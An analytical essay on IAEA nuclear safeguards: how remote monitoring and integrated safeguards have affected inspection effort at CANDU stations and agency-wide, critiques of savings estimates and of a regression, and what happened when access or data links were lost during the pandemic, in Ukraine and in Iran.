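Most power reactors have to shut down before anyone can open the core. A shutdown is easy to notice from outside, so inspectors can concentrate on the refuelling periods and rely on seals and cameras in between. Canada's CANDU reactors refuel while running, and small bundles of fuel enter and leave on most days. Gao and Desta (2016), in *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*, put the number of used bundles at about 5,000 per reactor per year, an average of almost 14 a day.

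Those bundles spend seven to ten years in a pool before the operator moves them to dry storage. Each transfer breaks the continuity of knowledge unless a person or instrument tracks the fuel. Inspectors need evidence that the operator loaded used fuel into the container, that the same fuel reached the store, and that it stayed there. By 2016, Canada had more than 2,000 dry storage containers of one type alone, and operators were adding more every week. The IAEA and the Canadian regulator considered sealing containers and checking the seals unsustainable in the long term.

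*CANDU Non Proliferation and Safeguards, a Good Story* describes the traditional routine at a CANDU station as an annual inventory, quarterly interim inspections of spent fuel, and checks on fuel arriving and leaving. Instruments already did part of this work. Canada and the IAEA had been developing them for CANDU reactors since the late 1970s because inspectors could not realistically watch every bundle leave. Even so, Whitlock and Trask (2011) noted that CANDU reactors cost the IAEA more to safeguard than other designs.

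Some remedies required no monitoring equipment. Operators set aside areas for lining up several filled containers so that inspectors could seal more of them per visit. If an operator fills one container a week, sealing each one separately takes 52 visits a year, while sealing four at a time takes 13. An evaluation that credited the whole fall in visits to cameras would miss this change in scheduling. The IAEA was also developing laser checks to replace metal seals on the containers.

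### Canada under integrated safeguards

The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for Canada in 2005, but it needed time to change its inspections. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the national regulator, worked with the IAEA and the operators for more than two years on a new approach to transfers to dry storage. CNSC's *Annual Report 2006-2007* says the first stage of integrated safeguards began on 1 January 2007 and covered research reactors and dry stores where no fuel was moving. The new approach to transfers began at stations with several reactors on 1 March 2007. Anyone who compared inspection effort before and after 2005 would therefore count about two years of transfers under the old approach as part of the new system.

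Kent, in *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors*, writes that integrated safeguards and the planning approach that followed "significantly reduced" the IAEA's overall effort in Canada, but gives no figure. Kent works for the CNSC, which assists the IAEA at inspections and supported the new rules. Canada still received the third-most IAEA inspection effort of any state. This rank is weak evidence of the size of the reduction, because a country with many large facilities could keep the same rank even if its inspection days were halved.

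The cause of the reduction is also uncertain. Whitlock and Trask credited both remote monitoring and less frequent inspections with savings at CANDU reactors, particularly in countries under integrated safeguards. Canada had other advantages that made inspections easier to reduce, including inspectors based at the IAEA's Toronto office, nuclear material accounts kept nearly up to date, and operators who could receive inspectors with little or no notice. Without yearly PDIs for each station and the dates when equipment began to transmit data, nobody can calculate how much of the reduction came from remote monitoring.

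Not all later changes reduced visits. In 2016, the IAEA approved a revised approach for Canada that added equipment for tracking spent fuel, modified the random inspections of fresh fuel, and brought back annual inventory verifications. Their return suggests that some facilities had not been receiving one every year. A count of inspections over this period would reflect both the reductions due to equipment and the verifications that the IAEA restored.

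### The equipment-based approach at CANDU stations

IAEA inspectors carry out about 30 unannounced inspections a year at Canada's CANDU stations. The main project under the revised approach aims to track spent fuel with instruments from the pool to dry storage. Kanasewich writes in *Canada’s Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* that these instruments may reduce the need for in-person checks on loading and transfers. The reduction is still only expected, and its size is not settled.

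At Point Lepreau, which has one reactor, the IAEA intends to install an underwater counter to record the fuel bundles going into each container, more cameras to follow the container, and a radiation detector on the transport vehicle to confirm that the container still holds radioactive material on the way. With this equipment in place, the IAEA plans no unannounced inspections there. The three larger stations would also get more cameras and vehicle detectors, but inspectors would continue to arrive unannounced to verify loading, as set out in CNSC's *Implementation of the Revised State Level Approach for Safeguards in Canada* (2023).

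This difference limits the likely reduction in inspection effort. Point Lepreau was one of 17 CANDU reactors operating in Canada in mid-2024. If unannounced inspections were spread evenly across the reactors, only about two of the 30 would take place there. Any larger reduction would have to come from the other three stations, where the IAEA intends to keep some of the visits. Point Lepreau may still offer the largest reduction in travel per visit, because it is in New Brunswick, while the other stations and the IAEA's Toronto office are in Ontario.

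Kanasewich expected the project to take five years and cost several million dollars. The reactors began commercial operation between 1971 and 1993, and their owners modified the designs over the years, so the IAEA cannot install the same equipment everywhere. At each site, engineers have to find places where the instruments will not interfere with the reactor's safety or operation, and supply them with power and connections. The IAEA, the regulator and the operator then have to agree on who pays.

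During the review, the operators objected to proposed checks that would have required them to move spent fuel more often, which creates a safety risk. They also worried about installation and running costs, and about having to connect the IAEA's mobile equipment themselves. They estimated that approving engineering changes would take two to three years and that managing the project would take about five. The IAEA modified its plans in response.

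The expected travel savings are too small to justify these costs. Suppose the equipment costs $5 million and lasts ten years, or $500,000 a year before interest, maintenance and data review. Replacing half of the 30 unannounced inspections would then cost about $33,000 per inspection avoided, and replacing all 30 would still cost nearly $17,000 each. A drive from Toronto to an Ontario station costs far less, and the inspector days saved are unlikely to make up the difference if each visit takes only a few PDIs.

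A better argument for the equipment is that it could improve coverage and prevent future visits. The CNSC expected the combination of instruments and inspections to be more effective than the existing routine, under which inspectors see only a sample of transfers. The stock of spent fuel is also growing. If the IAEA would need 60 inspections a year without the equipment, up from 30 now, avoiding 45 of them would make the equipment cost fall to about $11,000 per avoided inspection. That figure depends on a forecast of inspections and would not appear in a comparison with the present number.

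The CNSC had aimed to settle the plans by the end of 2023. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had finished installing surveillance cameras at one site and had completed the equipment specifications for one of three dry storage facilities, but it was still discussing installation at the other facilities. The reduction in unannounced inspections was still a forecast because so little of the system was in place.

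New reactors may avoid some of these costs. The CNSC is encouraging designers to plan for safeguards equipment before construction, when adding a cable route or a camera mount is relatively cheap. If a company then builds many identical reactors, the IAEA could repeat the same installation. That advantage can easily disappear, as it did at the Canadian stations, where reactors of the same basic type became different enough to need separate engineering work.

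### Interpreting the figures without a comparison group

The Japanese and Canadian figures differ in what they count and in whether anyone measured the later value.

| Site | Before | After | Basis of the later figure | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant | About 180 PDIs a year | About 50 | Plan | Operator |
| Tokai site, national inspectors | Conventional level | About 30% lower | Measured, excluding standby | National safeguards staff and operator |
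| Oarai laboratory | 5 PDIs a year | 6 | Forecast | Mainly the operator |
| Oarai site | Conventional level | About one-third lower | Forecast | Mainly the operator |
| Canada, all facilities | No figure | "Significantly reduced" | Regulator's description | Regulator |
| CANDU stations | About 30 unannounced inspections a year | Fewer | Expectation | Regulator |

Only the 30% reduction at Tokai is a measured percentage. It shows that a national inspectorate could spend fewer days at a complex plutonium site while the one-month timeliness goal stayed in force, so the relaxed goal for spent fuel cannot be the main explanation. Random inspections and frequent declarations might have reduced inspection days even without the new data links. To test that, the IAEA would have needed a similar site that changed its inspections at the same time without installing the equipment.

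Changes in plant activity can also distort a comparison. The conversion plant was between campaigns when the IAEA and Japan designed its random inspections, and a plant needs fewer measurements when it is less active. If activity across the Tokai site was lower during the test than in the years used for comparison, that may explain some of the 30% reduction. Dividing PDIs by the number of transfers or the amount of material processed would help correct for this, although some tasks, such as the annual inventory, take time even when little material is moving.

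Tokai was also an unusual choice because it used a great deal of inspector time, which left more to save than at most facilities, and already had unattended instruments that would have been expensive to add from scratch. Its results may therefore overstate the saving elsewhere. The people who reported the Japanese figures had also helped to design the new approaches and had good reason to publish successful cases.

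Canada's slow retrofit could provide a better test, because all the stations are under the same revised approach but will receive equipment at different times. Suppose that one station goes from ten unannounced inspections a year to four after installation, while similar stations still waiting for equipment go from ten to eight. The shared changes would explain a fall of about two, leaving four that the equipment might explain. The comparison would need several years of earlier counts for each station and would have to allow for differences in the amount of fuel moved. If the IAEA sent the freed inspectors to the stations without equipment, the extra visits there would make the equipment appear more effective than it was. CNSC staff take part in IAEA inspections, so the regulator could count the inspections at each station before the remaining equipment goes in.

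## Agency-wide savings figures and statistical tests

Tokai and the Canadian stations are unusual sites, so they are a poor guide to how much remote monitoring saves across all the facilities the IAEA inspects. The agency-wide evidence consists of a few estimates by the IAEA and outside experts, and one statistical analysis. These findings conflict even on whether remote monitoring is associated with fewer inspection days.

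### The IAEA's count for 2010

In its annual report for 2010, the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring had saved about 277 PDIs that year. The nearest available total is 7,394 PDIs for 2014, the sum of the figures for individual groups of states in the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015). The saving is just under 4% of that total. The 2010 total was probably somewhat different, but the share would be between 3% and 5% for any total from about 5,500 to 9,200 PDIs.

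According to the IAEA, remote monitoring reduces effort because inspectors travel to a facility less often, or spend less time there because they can concentrate on other checks. The saving can only be estimated, by subtracting the PDIs each facility used from the number it would have needed without the data link. That estimate depends on the inspection rules assumed for the comparison. By the end of 2011, the IAEA had 51 states under integrated safeguards. If it compared their facilities with the old quarterly schedule, it credited the equipment with eliminating some visits that integrated safeguards had already removed.

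The number of IAEA systems in remote monitoring mode rose from 138 in 2007 to 258 in 2010, then more slowly to 271 in 2011. Between 2007 and 2010, radiation monitors grew faster than cameras, from 42 to 108. The 2011 systems were spread across 109 facilities, so the 277 PDIs saved amount to about two and a half per connected facility per year, slightly more than a one-day visit by two inspectors. If the saving per facility stayed the same, the 165 facilities connected in 2023 would save about 420 PDIs a year.

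These numbers look small partly because PDIs exclude much of an inspector's work. The 7,394 PDIs in 2014 took 12,734 calendar days in the field, or about 1.7 days each, so 277 PDIs correspond to roughly 480 calendar days. The IAEA had 223 inspector-years available in 2014, or about 33 PDIs per inspector-year. At that rate, saving 277 PDIs would free about eight inspectors. The true number is lower, because inspectors also evaluate states and attend training, and fewer visits do not reduce that work.

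The cash saving was modest. The IAEA spent €7.4 million of its regular safeguards budget on travel in 2014, or about €1,000 per PDI. At that rate, avoiding 277 PDIs would save about €277,000, or about 0.2% of the €124.4 million the IAEA spent from that budget. The main benefit was therefore the saving in inspectors' time, as the planners of the 1990s had expected.

### The end of quarterly inspections

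A change in the rules probably saved at least as much inspection effort. Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation*, estimate that the IAEA saved "several hundred days of inspection" at light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, by ending routine quarterly inspections under integrated safeguards. They do not say whether this is per year or a total over several years.

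A yearly saving of that size is plausible. If 150 reactors each lost three visits a year, and each visit took one PDI, the IAEA would save 450 PDIs before adding random inspections. As a rough check, power reactors inspected in 2014 in states under integrated safeguards averaged 3.3 inspections and 7.1 PDIs each. Those in states with an additional protocol but no broader conclusion averaged 4.4 inspections and 7.6 PDIs. The second group had only seven reactors, however. The first included CANDU reactors, which take more effort, so the difference may be larger for light-water reactors alone.

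Cooley and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented or analysed such savings. Some of their examples involve neither data links nor new rules. One operator coordinated work at three facilities so that a single team could carry out the timeliness inspections at all of them. The regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo doubled the number of days inspectors could spend on inspections. An office can therefore reduce travel while PDIs stay the same or rise.

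In the same paper, Cooley and colleagues try to measure efficiency by dividing regular-budget spending on safeguards by the number of states for which the IAEA drew conclusions. The result was €0.63 million per state in 2010 and €0.78 million in 2019. They call this stable because each year's figure was about 1.0 times the one before. But rounding that ratio to one decimal place hides a rise of 2% or 3% a year, and these rises added up to 24% over nine years. Spending per significant quantity of nuclear material, not adjusted for inflation, rose by only 3%, from about €640 to €660.

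They infer that better instruments have had little effect on efficiency. Neither ratio is good evidence for that. Member states held the budget nearly flat as a matter of policy, so spending depended more on what those states would pay than on the IAEA's workload.

### A regression on four decades of data

In 2024 a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories and the Georgia Institute of Technology published the first statistical test of these savings. It uses the IAEA's yearly figures from 1980, when the agency began to report PDI consistently, to 2022. The method is linear regression, which looks for the weighted sum of several variables that comes closest to the recorded PDIs across all the years:

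*PDI in a year = constant + a × states under integrated safeguards + b × remote data streams + c × additional protocols in force + other terms + error*

Each weight, or coefficient, estimates how much PDI changes when one variable rises by one and the others stay the same. If remote monitoring reduces inspection effort, *b* should be negative.

The full model has eight variables. Four represent a growing workload: significant quantities of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and additional protocols in force. Three represent innovations that might save effort: integrated safeguards, remote data transmission, and spending from states' voluntary contributions, which often pays for equipment and training. The eighth is the calendar year, to allow for steady growth.

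The analysis then drops variables in two ways. One minimises the Akaike information criterion, a score that balances closeness of fit against the number of variables. The other repeatedly removes the least significant variable until all the rest are statistically significant. As a robustness check, the analysis repeats the exercise with the number of inspections in place of PDI.

| Outcome | Variables in the model | Integrated safeguards, per state | Remote monitoring, per data stream |
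|---|---|---|---|
| PDI | All eight | −176 | About +2.5 |
| PDI | Best Akaike score | −178 | About +2.5 |
| PDI | Significant variables only | Negative | Dropped |
| Inspections | All eight | Not significant | Not significant |
| Inspections | Best Akaike score | Small, not significant | Dropped |
| Inspections | Significant variables only | Dropped | Dropped |
| Inspections | Three innovations and year | −9.5 | Small increase |

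Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer PDIs a year, and each additional data stream with about 2.5 more. Voluntary spending had almost no effect in any model. The result for integrated safeguards holds across the PDI models, but the result for remote monitoring does not appear in the smallest one.

The robustness check, which uses the number of inspections as the outcome, is less reassuring. None of the three innovations is significant until the analysis removes the four workload variables, which are the factors most likely to explain why the IAEA had more to inspect. The models without those variables account for little of the variation. The coefficient on additional protocols also changes sign, from positive for PDIs to negative for inspections.

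One reported measure of fit is also doubtful. The share of variation explained is 0.59 for the inspection model with the best Akaike score, but 0.92 for the one with only significant variables. If both models used the same years, a share of 0.92 would have given the second model the better score. Either they used different years because of gaps in the data, or the 0.92 is a mistake. A mistake is likely, because the paper later describes the same figure as small.

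### Taking the coefficients literally

The coefficients become implausible when multiplied by the number of states and data streams. The IAEA had about 1,790 data streams in 2022, so at 2.5 PDIs each, remote monitoring would have added about 4,475 PDIs that year. Integrated safeguards applied in 69 states, so at 176 PDIs each, they would have saved about 12,100. That saving is well above the 7,394 PDIs used in 2014 and close to the 14,302 calendar days the IAEA recorded in 2023, even though calendar days include travel.

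In 2014, the 53 states under integrated safeguards used 3,824 PDIs in total. If the new rules had saved 176 PDIs in each state, those states would have needed about 13,150 PDIs without them, so the rules would have cut their inspection effort by 71%. Xerri and Nackaerts had forecast a saving of about 5% of all PDIs.

The states also differ too much for one average to be very informative, and the regression gives the Holy See's move to integrated safeguards the same weight as Japan's. Of the 53 states, 21 used no PDIs in 2014, including the Holy See, Monaco and the Seychelles, which have little or no nuclear material to inspect. Only six used more than 176. Japan used 1,467, and together with Canada, South Korea and Germany it accounted for 71% of the group's total.

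The PDI and inspection results are also hard to reconcile. If the 176 PDIs saved per state all came from the 9.5 avoided inspections, each of those inspections would have taken more than 18 PDIs, compared with an average of 3.5 in 2014. Shorter inspections could explain part of the gap, since they save PDIs without reducing the number of inspections, but they probably do not explain a difference this large.

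### Why the results are unreliable

The data contain at most 43 yearly observations for eight variables, and fewer of them are informative about the innovations. Remote transmission began in 1998 and integrated safeguards in 2001, so the data include only 25 years with the first and 22 with the second. Successive years also resemble each other. If PDI was high in 2015 because a large plant was busy, it was probably high in 2016 for the same reason. Standard significance tests treat the two years as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

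Additional protocols, integrated safeguards and data streams spread over the same years, so the regression provides little basis for separating their effects. The estimates can then show a large positive effect for one variable and a large negative effect for another, because the two mostly cancel out.

That may have happened here. The coefficients for additional protocols and integrated safeguards are similar in size but opposite in sign. If each additional protocol added 176 PDIs, the 124 in force at the end of 2014 would have added about 21,800, nearly three times the total the IAEA used. The model may still fit the yearly totals, but neither coefficient is a believable estimate of what happened when a state changed its status. Including the calendar year in the model removes only a straight-line trend, so comparing year-to-year changes would be a stricter test.

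Remote monitoring is also hard to count consistently. Over the years the IAEA has reported it by state, by facility and by system, and one system can send several data streams. In mid-2012 the IAEA had 280 authorised systems: 163 surveillance systems with 614 cameras, and 117 radiation monitoring systems. Counting each camera separately gives 731 items for the same equipment, so a change in counting method could look like rapid growth.

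The measure of inspection effort may have a similar problem. The 2024 analysis says that pandemic quarantine in 2021 amounted to over 14% of all person-days in the field. That percentage matches the figures in World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels* only if the total is calendar days (2,135 days of quarantine against more than 14,600 in the field). The analysis may have used calendar days only for this comparison. But if calendar days also replaced PDI in the later years of the data, effort would appear to jump. In 2014 the two measures differed by about 5,300 days, more than the increase that a literal reading attributes to data streams.

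Even perfect counts would not show how much of a change in inspection effort the equipment caused. The IAEA tends to install equipment where it expects more work, and Smartt describes the growing number of dry-storage casks as both a strain on inspectors and an opportunity for remote transmission. In the year to mid-2012, the IAEA developed or improved remote monitoring approaches for Canada, Japan, Romania and the United States. Canada and Romania both have CANDU reactors, where fuel moves constantly. A store might need 20 PDIs a year, then 40 when transfers double. If a new data link cuts the 40 to 30, the equipment saves 10 PDIs a year, but recorded effort still rises by 10 after installation.

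Other work was growing at the same time. Between 2010 and 2014, the amount of material under safeguards rose by 12% and the number of facilities and other locations by 8%. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) states that the effort needed to meet the agency's legal obligations was still increasing. The regression controls for material and facilities, but not for unusual demands such as verifying the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran already accounted for 1,692 PDIs in 2014, which was 23% of the total and more than Japan. Extra work there could have raised PDI in the same years that data streams multiplied elsewhere.

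The IAEA may also have used the time it saved for other checks, an explanation proposed in the 2024 analysis. The number of inspectors changes slowly. The IAEA's operations divisions had 227 at the end of 2014, four more than a year earlier. If there is always a backlog of useful inspections, total PDI depends mainly on how many inspectors are available. Remote monitoring could then save hundreds of PDIs at connected facilities without reducing the total.

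Better data exist for testing integrated safeguards. The IAEA's implementation reports list PDIs for each state, so someone with the full series could compare Japan's PDIs before and after 2004, excluding other states such as the Holy See. Testing remote monitoring would require comparing facilities, because a single state can have both connected and unconnected ones.

### How the count and the regression can both be right

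The IAEA's count estimates how many PDIs the same work would have required without data links, whereas the regression tests whether the IAEA used more PDIs in years with more data streams, after adjusting for a handful of other variables. Suppose an inspectorate uses 7,000 PDIs in a year without remote monitoring. Five years later its workload would require 7,800, but data links save 300, so it uses 7,500. The count correctly shows a saving of 300. But the yearly total has risen by 500 as data streams have increased, so a regression that does not fully adjust for the growth in workload will give the streams a positive coefficient.

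A saving of 277 PDIs would be hard to detect in yearly totals. Between 2013 and 2014, calendar days in the field rose by 957, or 8%, about twice the saving when both are measured in the same unit. The positive coefficient is therefore weak evidence that remote monitoring increases inspection effort. The 277 PDIs are a better estimate of the direct saving, although the IAEA produced the figure itself and had an interest in showing that its equipment worked. The regression is still evidence against any claim that data links have sharply reduced the agency's total inspection days.

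### Review work at headquarters

Both the count and the regression measure only time at facilities. They therefore give an incomplete picture of changes in total working time, as these examples show:

| Change | PDI | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of review move from a facility to headquarters, sparing a day on site | Falls by 1 | About the same, apart from travel |
| Software cuts eight hours of review at headquarters to two | No change | Falls by 6 hours |
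| Software cuts an inspector's day on site from seven hours to four | No change | Falls by 3 hours |
| Software removes the need for a second day on site | Falls by 1 | Falls by up to 8 hours |

Reviewing the pictures can take a lot of time compared with the inspection days saved. If each of the 614 cameras connected in 2012 took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 65 million pictures a year. A person looking at five pictures a second would need about 3,600 hours to review them, or about 450 eight-hour days, which is more than the 277 PDIs saved in 2010. Inspectors would have had to do most of this review anyway if they had collected the pictures by hand.

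Image review software reduces this burden by selecting pictures that might show something relevant, such as a cask moving, so that a person can skip most of the rest. If it discarded 90% of the pictures in this example, 450 days of review would fall to 45. The IAEA reported a substantial saving from such software at seven Canadian facilities, but did not say how many hours it saved. The saving also depends on how far reviewers trust the software, because it would disappear if they checked all the discarded pictures themselves.

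Data-review tools can take a long time to reach routine use. The IAEA had finished and successfully tested the data-review part of its Integrated Review and Analysis Package by the end of 2014, but it was still extending the package to more facilities in 2025. Remote data also need storage and protection. In 2014 the IAEA warned that its safeguards computer system was having difficulty handling the growing volume of data and becoming more vulnerable to attack, and it planned a modernisation project to run until 2018. Remote monitoring produced only some of that data, so only part of the project's cost should be counted against the savings from remote monitoring.

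In 2014, technicians also spent 361 calendar days in the field on surveillance cameras and 473 on unattended monitoring systems, none of which counted as PDI. About 30% of the cameras and monitoring systems transmitted data. If those required an average amount of work, they accounted for roughly 250 of the 834 days, or about half of the 480 calendar days that correspond to the 2010 saving. But a camera needs repairs whether or not it has a data link, so only the additional work caused by the link should count against the saving. The link may also prevent some trips by warning of failures early.

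## What happened when inspectors or data links were cut off

Interruptions to inspections or data links can reveal more about remote monitoring than yearly totals do. From 2020 onward, the IAEA struggled to reach sites during the pandemic, lost data links in wartime Ukraine, and lost both data and access in Iran.

### The pandemic, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020 governments closed borders and airlines cancelled most flights, leaving some states with no commercial air service. Some nuclear sites also shut out visitors. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards implementation during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), all remote monitoring equipment operated normally that spring, and more than 1,700 data streams from 30 states continued to reach headquarters.

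Inspectors carried out 274 inspections from March to May 2020. The IAEA (2021) counted 1,680 from March to November, which leaves 1,406 for June to November, so the monthly average rose from about 91 to about 234. The size of this rebound is uncertain because inspections are never spread evenly over a year and because the IAEA warned against comparing its part-year figures with the same months of 2019. But a rebound fits the agency's plan, set out in June 2020, to postpone work that could wait and inspect more often later if necessary.

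The IAEA figures for 2020 and those for 2021 in the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* show a modest dip followed by a recovery:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-field verifications | 2,856 | Over 3,000 | 3,136 |
| Calendar days in the field | 12,767 | Over 14,600 | 14,302 |
| Days in quarantine | 2,362 | 2,136 | No figure |
| Facilities sending data | 142 | 148 | 165 |

Even in 2020, inspectors spent about as many days in the field as in 2014, when the total was 12,734. Between March and November 2020, they visited roughly as many facilities as in 2019.

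The IAEA's count of data streams hardly changed, from more than 1,600 in November 2020 to 1,640 at the end of 2021. The agency said it was relying more on remote transmission, but it must have done so mainly through existing links. New links would have needed technicians on site, and the IAEA had already postponed 22 trips to maintain or install equipment by the end of May 2020.

Inspectors spent 2,136 days in quarantine in 2021, equal to over 14% of the 14,600 days they spent in the field that year. World Nuclear News describes the quarantine days as additional to the field days, which would bring the total time away to about 16,700 days. Quarantine also made it harder to visit several countries on one trip, so inspectors made more and longer trips to do the same work.

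IAEA inspectors still travelled, partly because only about one site in nine had a data link and partly because cameras could not replace the annual inventory or an unannounced inspection. The IAEA called the difficulty of carrying out short-notice and unannounced inspections its most significant challenge of 2020, and it had to devise substitute measures for each state affected. Quarantine was a particular problem because inspectors who had to isolate in a country for up to 14 days before visiting a plant could not arrive there unannounced.

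To keep inspectors travelling, the IAEA chartered aircraft for the first time in its history, drawing on €3.93 million in extra contributions, including €1.78 million for travel to Iran. By early 2021, the flights had carried about 200 inspectors and technicians to ten states. The IAEA would probably not have paid for them if the transmitted data had been enough.

Inspectors who lived near the sites had less trouble travelling, but they could not enter closed plants. Staff at the Tokyo and Toronto offices carried out 71 of the 274 inspections that spring, or 26%. In a normal year Japan and Canada account for about 24% of all inspections, so having staff in the country seems to have raised the two countries' share only slightly.

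For 2020 the IAEA drew conclusions for every state with a safeguards agreement, 184 in all, except North Korea, where it had not been applying safeguards. According to the IAEA's *In-field Nuclear Verification Effort Continues to Grow*, inspectors completed the work carried over from 2020 in 2021. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that data and seals can cover a delay of some months in visiting a connected site, but because inspectors eventually went, it is weak evidence that they can replace the visit.

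### Ukraine from 2022

Russian forces seized the Chornobyl site in February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in early March. In the second week of March, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its instruments at both sites. After an ordinary fault, an inspector can collect the recordings in person, but the fighting made that too dangerous.

Russian forces left Chornobyl at the end of March. An IAEA team arrived in late April, partly to repair the monitoring systems, and data transmission later resumed. The link from Zaporizhzhya also came back, but it failed again in late May and in June. An IAEA mission reached that plant on 1 September, and some of its members stayed.

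When inspectors return after an outage, they can check the housing for tampering, download the instrument's local copy of the data, verify the signatures and look for gaps in the timestamps. This works only if the instrument had enough memory and never lost power. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 26,000 pictures in 90 days. If it can store only 20,000, it will run out of space after about ten weeks, and inspectors may have to measure the material again.

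The IAEA says its instruments played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors had limited access, "particularly in Ukraine". But it does not separate the contributions of seals, data links and local recording, which can continue through an outage.

The central spent fuel store on the Chornobyl site is a more direct test of remote transmission, because its safeguards approach relies on unattended monitoring with data links. The store takes fuel from the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine power plants. The war halted those transfers in 2022, and they had resumed by mid-2025. The pause made monitoring easier, because the cameras only had to show that nothing had moved.

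Once transfers resume, instruments have to follow each shipment. An outage of a few hours could then leave a gap in one cask's record, and the fuel is difficult to check again once it is sealed inside. The years without transfers therefore provide little evidence of how well the system would cope with an outage during normal operation. The IAEA nevertheless chose the same design for the building over Chornobyl's damaged reactor, where it expected to finish installing the supporting infrastructure in 2026.

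### Iran from 2021

Iran was among the most heavily inspected states before it restricted monitoring. In 2019, inspectors spent 1,103 person-days there and carried out more than 400 inspections (Tirone, 2020, *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year*). Some monitoring went beyond ordinary safeguards. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, for example, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

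On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the nuclear deal's monitoring measures. Its letter announcing the decision, quoted by the IAEA (2021), listed the additional protocol and the "use of modern technologies and long term presence of IAEA" among the measures it would stop. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear facilities under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

A temporary agreement let the IAEA's equipment keep recording, but Iran kept the recordings. The IAEA might be able to fill the gap later if it received them. Grossi, the director general, said in November 2021 that the arrangement had helped maintain continuity of knowledge, but that repeatedly extending it was becoming "a significant challenge" to restoring that continuity (IAEA, 2021). In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras installed under the nuclear deal, so they made no further recordings for the IAEA to recover.

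Iran and the IAEA agreed on further monitoring in a joint statement of March 2023 (IAEA 2023), but the centrifuge workshops stayed closed to inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had not had access to the workshops since February 2021 and could give no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges.

Inspections of declared facilities continued until 13 June 2025, when Israel began to attack Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its verification work that day and, by the end of the month, had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return in September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran ended that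 agreement on 20 November. Verification stopped again on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched new attacks.

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

The IAEA could conclude very little about the rest of Iran's programme. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. That material contained up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, which is more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. A year later the agency could not say how much of the material Iran had or where it was. The standard timeliness goal for such material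 is one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not checked Iran's for about 17 months.

Other sources filled only a small part of the gap. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried. The IAEA also did not know the location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

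If Iran lets inspectors back in, they will have to do much more than restart cameras. The IAEA first needs Iran to report what happened to each damaged facility and its material. Inspectors then have to locate and measure the material and check the design of the new plant. In its November 2026 report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

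### Why later data may not fill a gap

How much inspectors can recover depends on whether a record of the gap exists. They can review the pictures later if a link fails while a camera keeps recording, or if a state withholds recordings and then hands over a complete set with valid signatures. In both cases the IAEA can eventually confirm that nothing happened, but it has lost the early warning and cannot, for example, meet a one-month timeliness goal with recordings that arrive after nine months.

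If no record exists, inspectors have to infer what happened from what they find afterwards. This is feasible for a fixed number of items. Suppose a store held 50 identified casks before the gap. If inspectors find all 50 afterwards and measurements confirm their contents, the material is still there, although someone might have moved it in the meantime. The inspectors can then seal the casks and begin a new record.

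Production is much harder to reconstruct. Suppose inspectors last verified 100 kilograms of enriched uranium at a plant that can make up to 5 kilograms a month. After a year without monitoring, they find 130 kilograms, and the operator's records show that the plant made 30. The figures agree, but the plant could have made 60 and sent the other 30 elsewhere. Measuring the stock more precisely would not rule this out.

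The amount that could be hidden grows with the length of the gap. After two years, the same plant could have made 120 kilograms. Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by checking how much raw material and electricity the plant used and how worn its machines are. But the operator supplies much of this evidence, and a careful operator could make false records agree with each other.

Centrifuge parts are even harder to trace, because nuclear material accounts do not cover them. If inspectors later find 1,000 centrifuges, they cannot tell whether the workshops made parts for 1,000 or for 1,200. New cameras would show only what the workshops made from then on. The monitoring gap that began in 2021 also makes it harder to rule out a hidden enrichment plant, since Iran could have equipped one with centrifuges that the IAEA never saw.

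### Technical failure, danger and refusal

An inspectorate that has cut its staff because it was receiving remote data would face different problems depending on why the data stopped. Isolated technical failures are the easiest to handle. Suppose the inspectorate covers 100 sites and data links have allowed it to cut visits to each from four a year to one. With two inspectors at each one-day visit, the total falls from 800 PDIs a year to 200, or 50 a quarter. If links fail at five sites, one extra visit to each takes only 10 PDIs.

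A fault in software that all the sites share could be much worse. If every link failed for a quarter and the instruments kept no usable local copy, the inspectorate would need to visit all 100 sites. That would take 200 PDIs in a quarter when it had staff for 50. It could not hire new inspectors in time, because they need training, and the IAEA's introductory course alone lasts six months. An inspectorate could keep some inspectors in reserve, but that would reduce the saving from remote monitoring.

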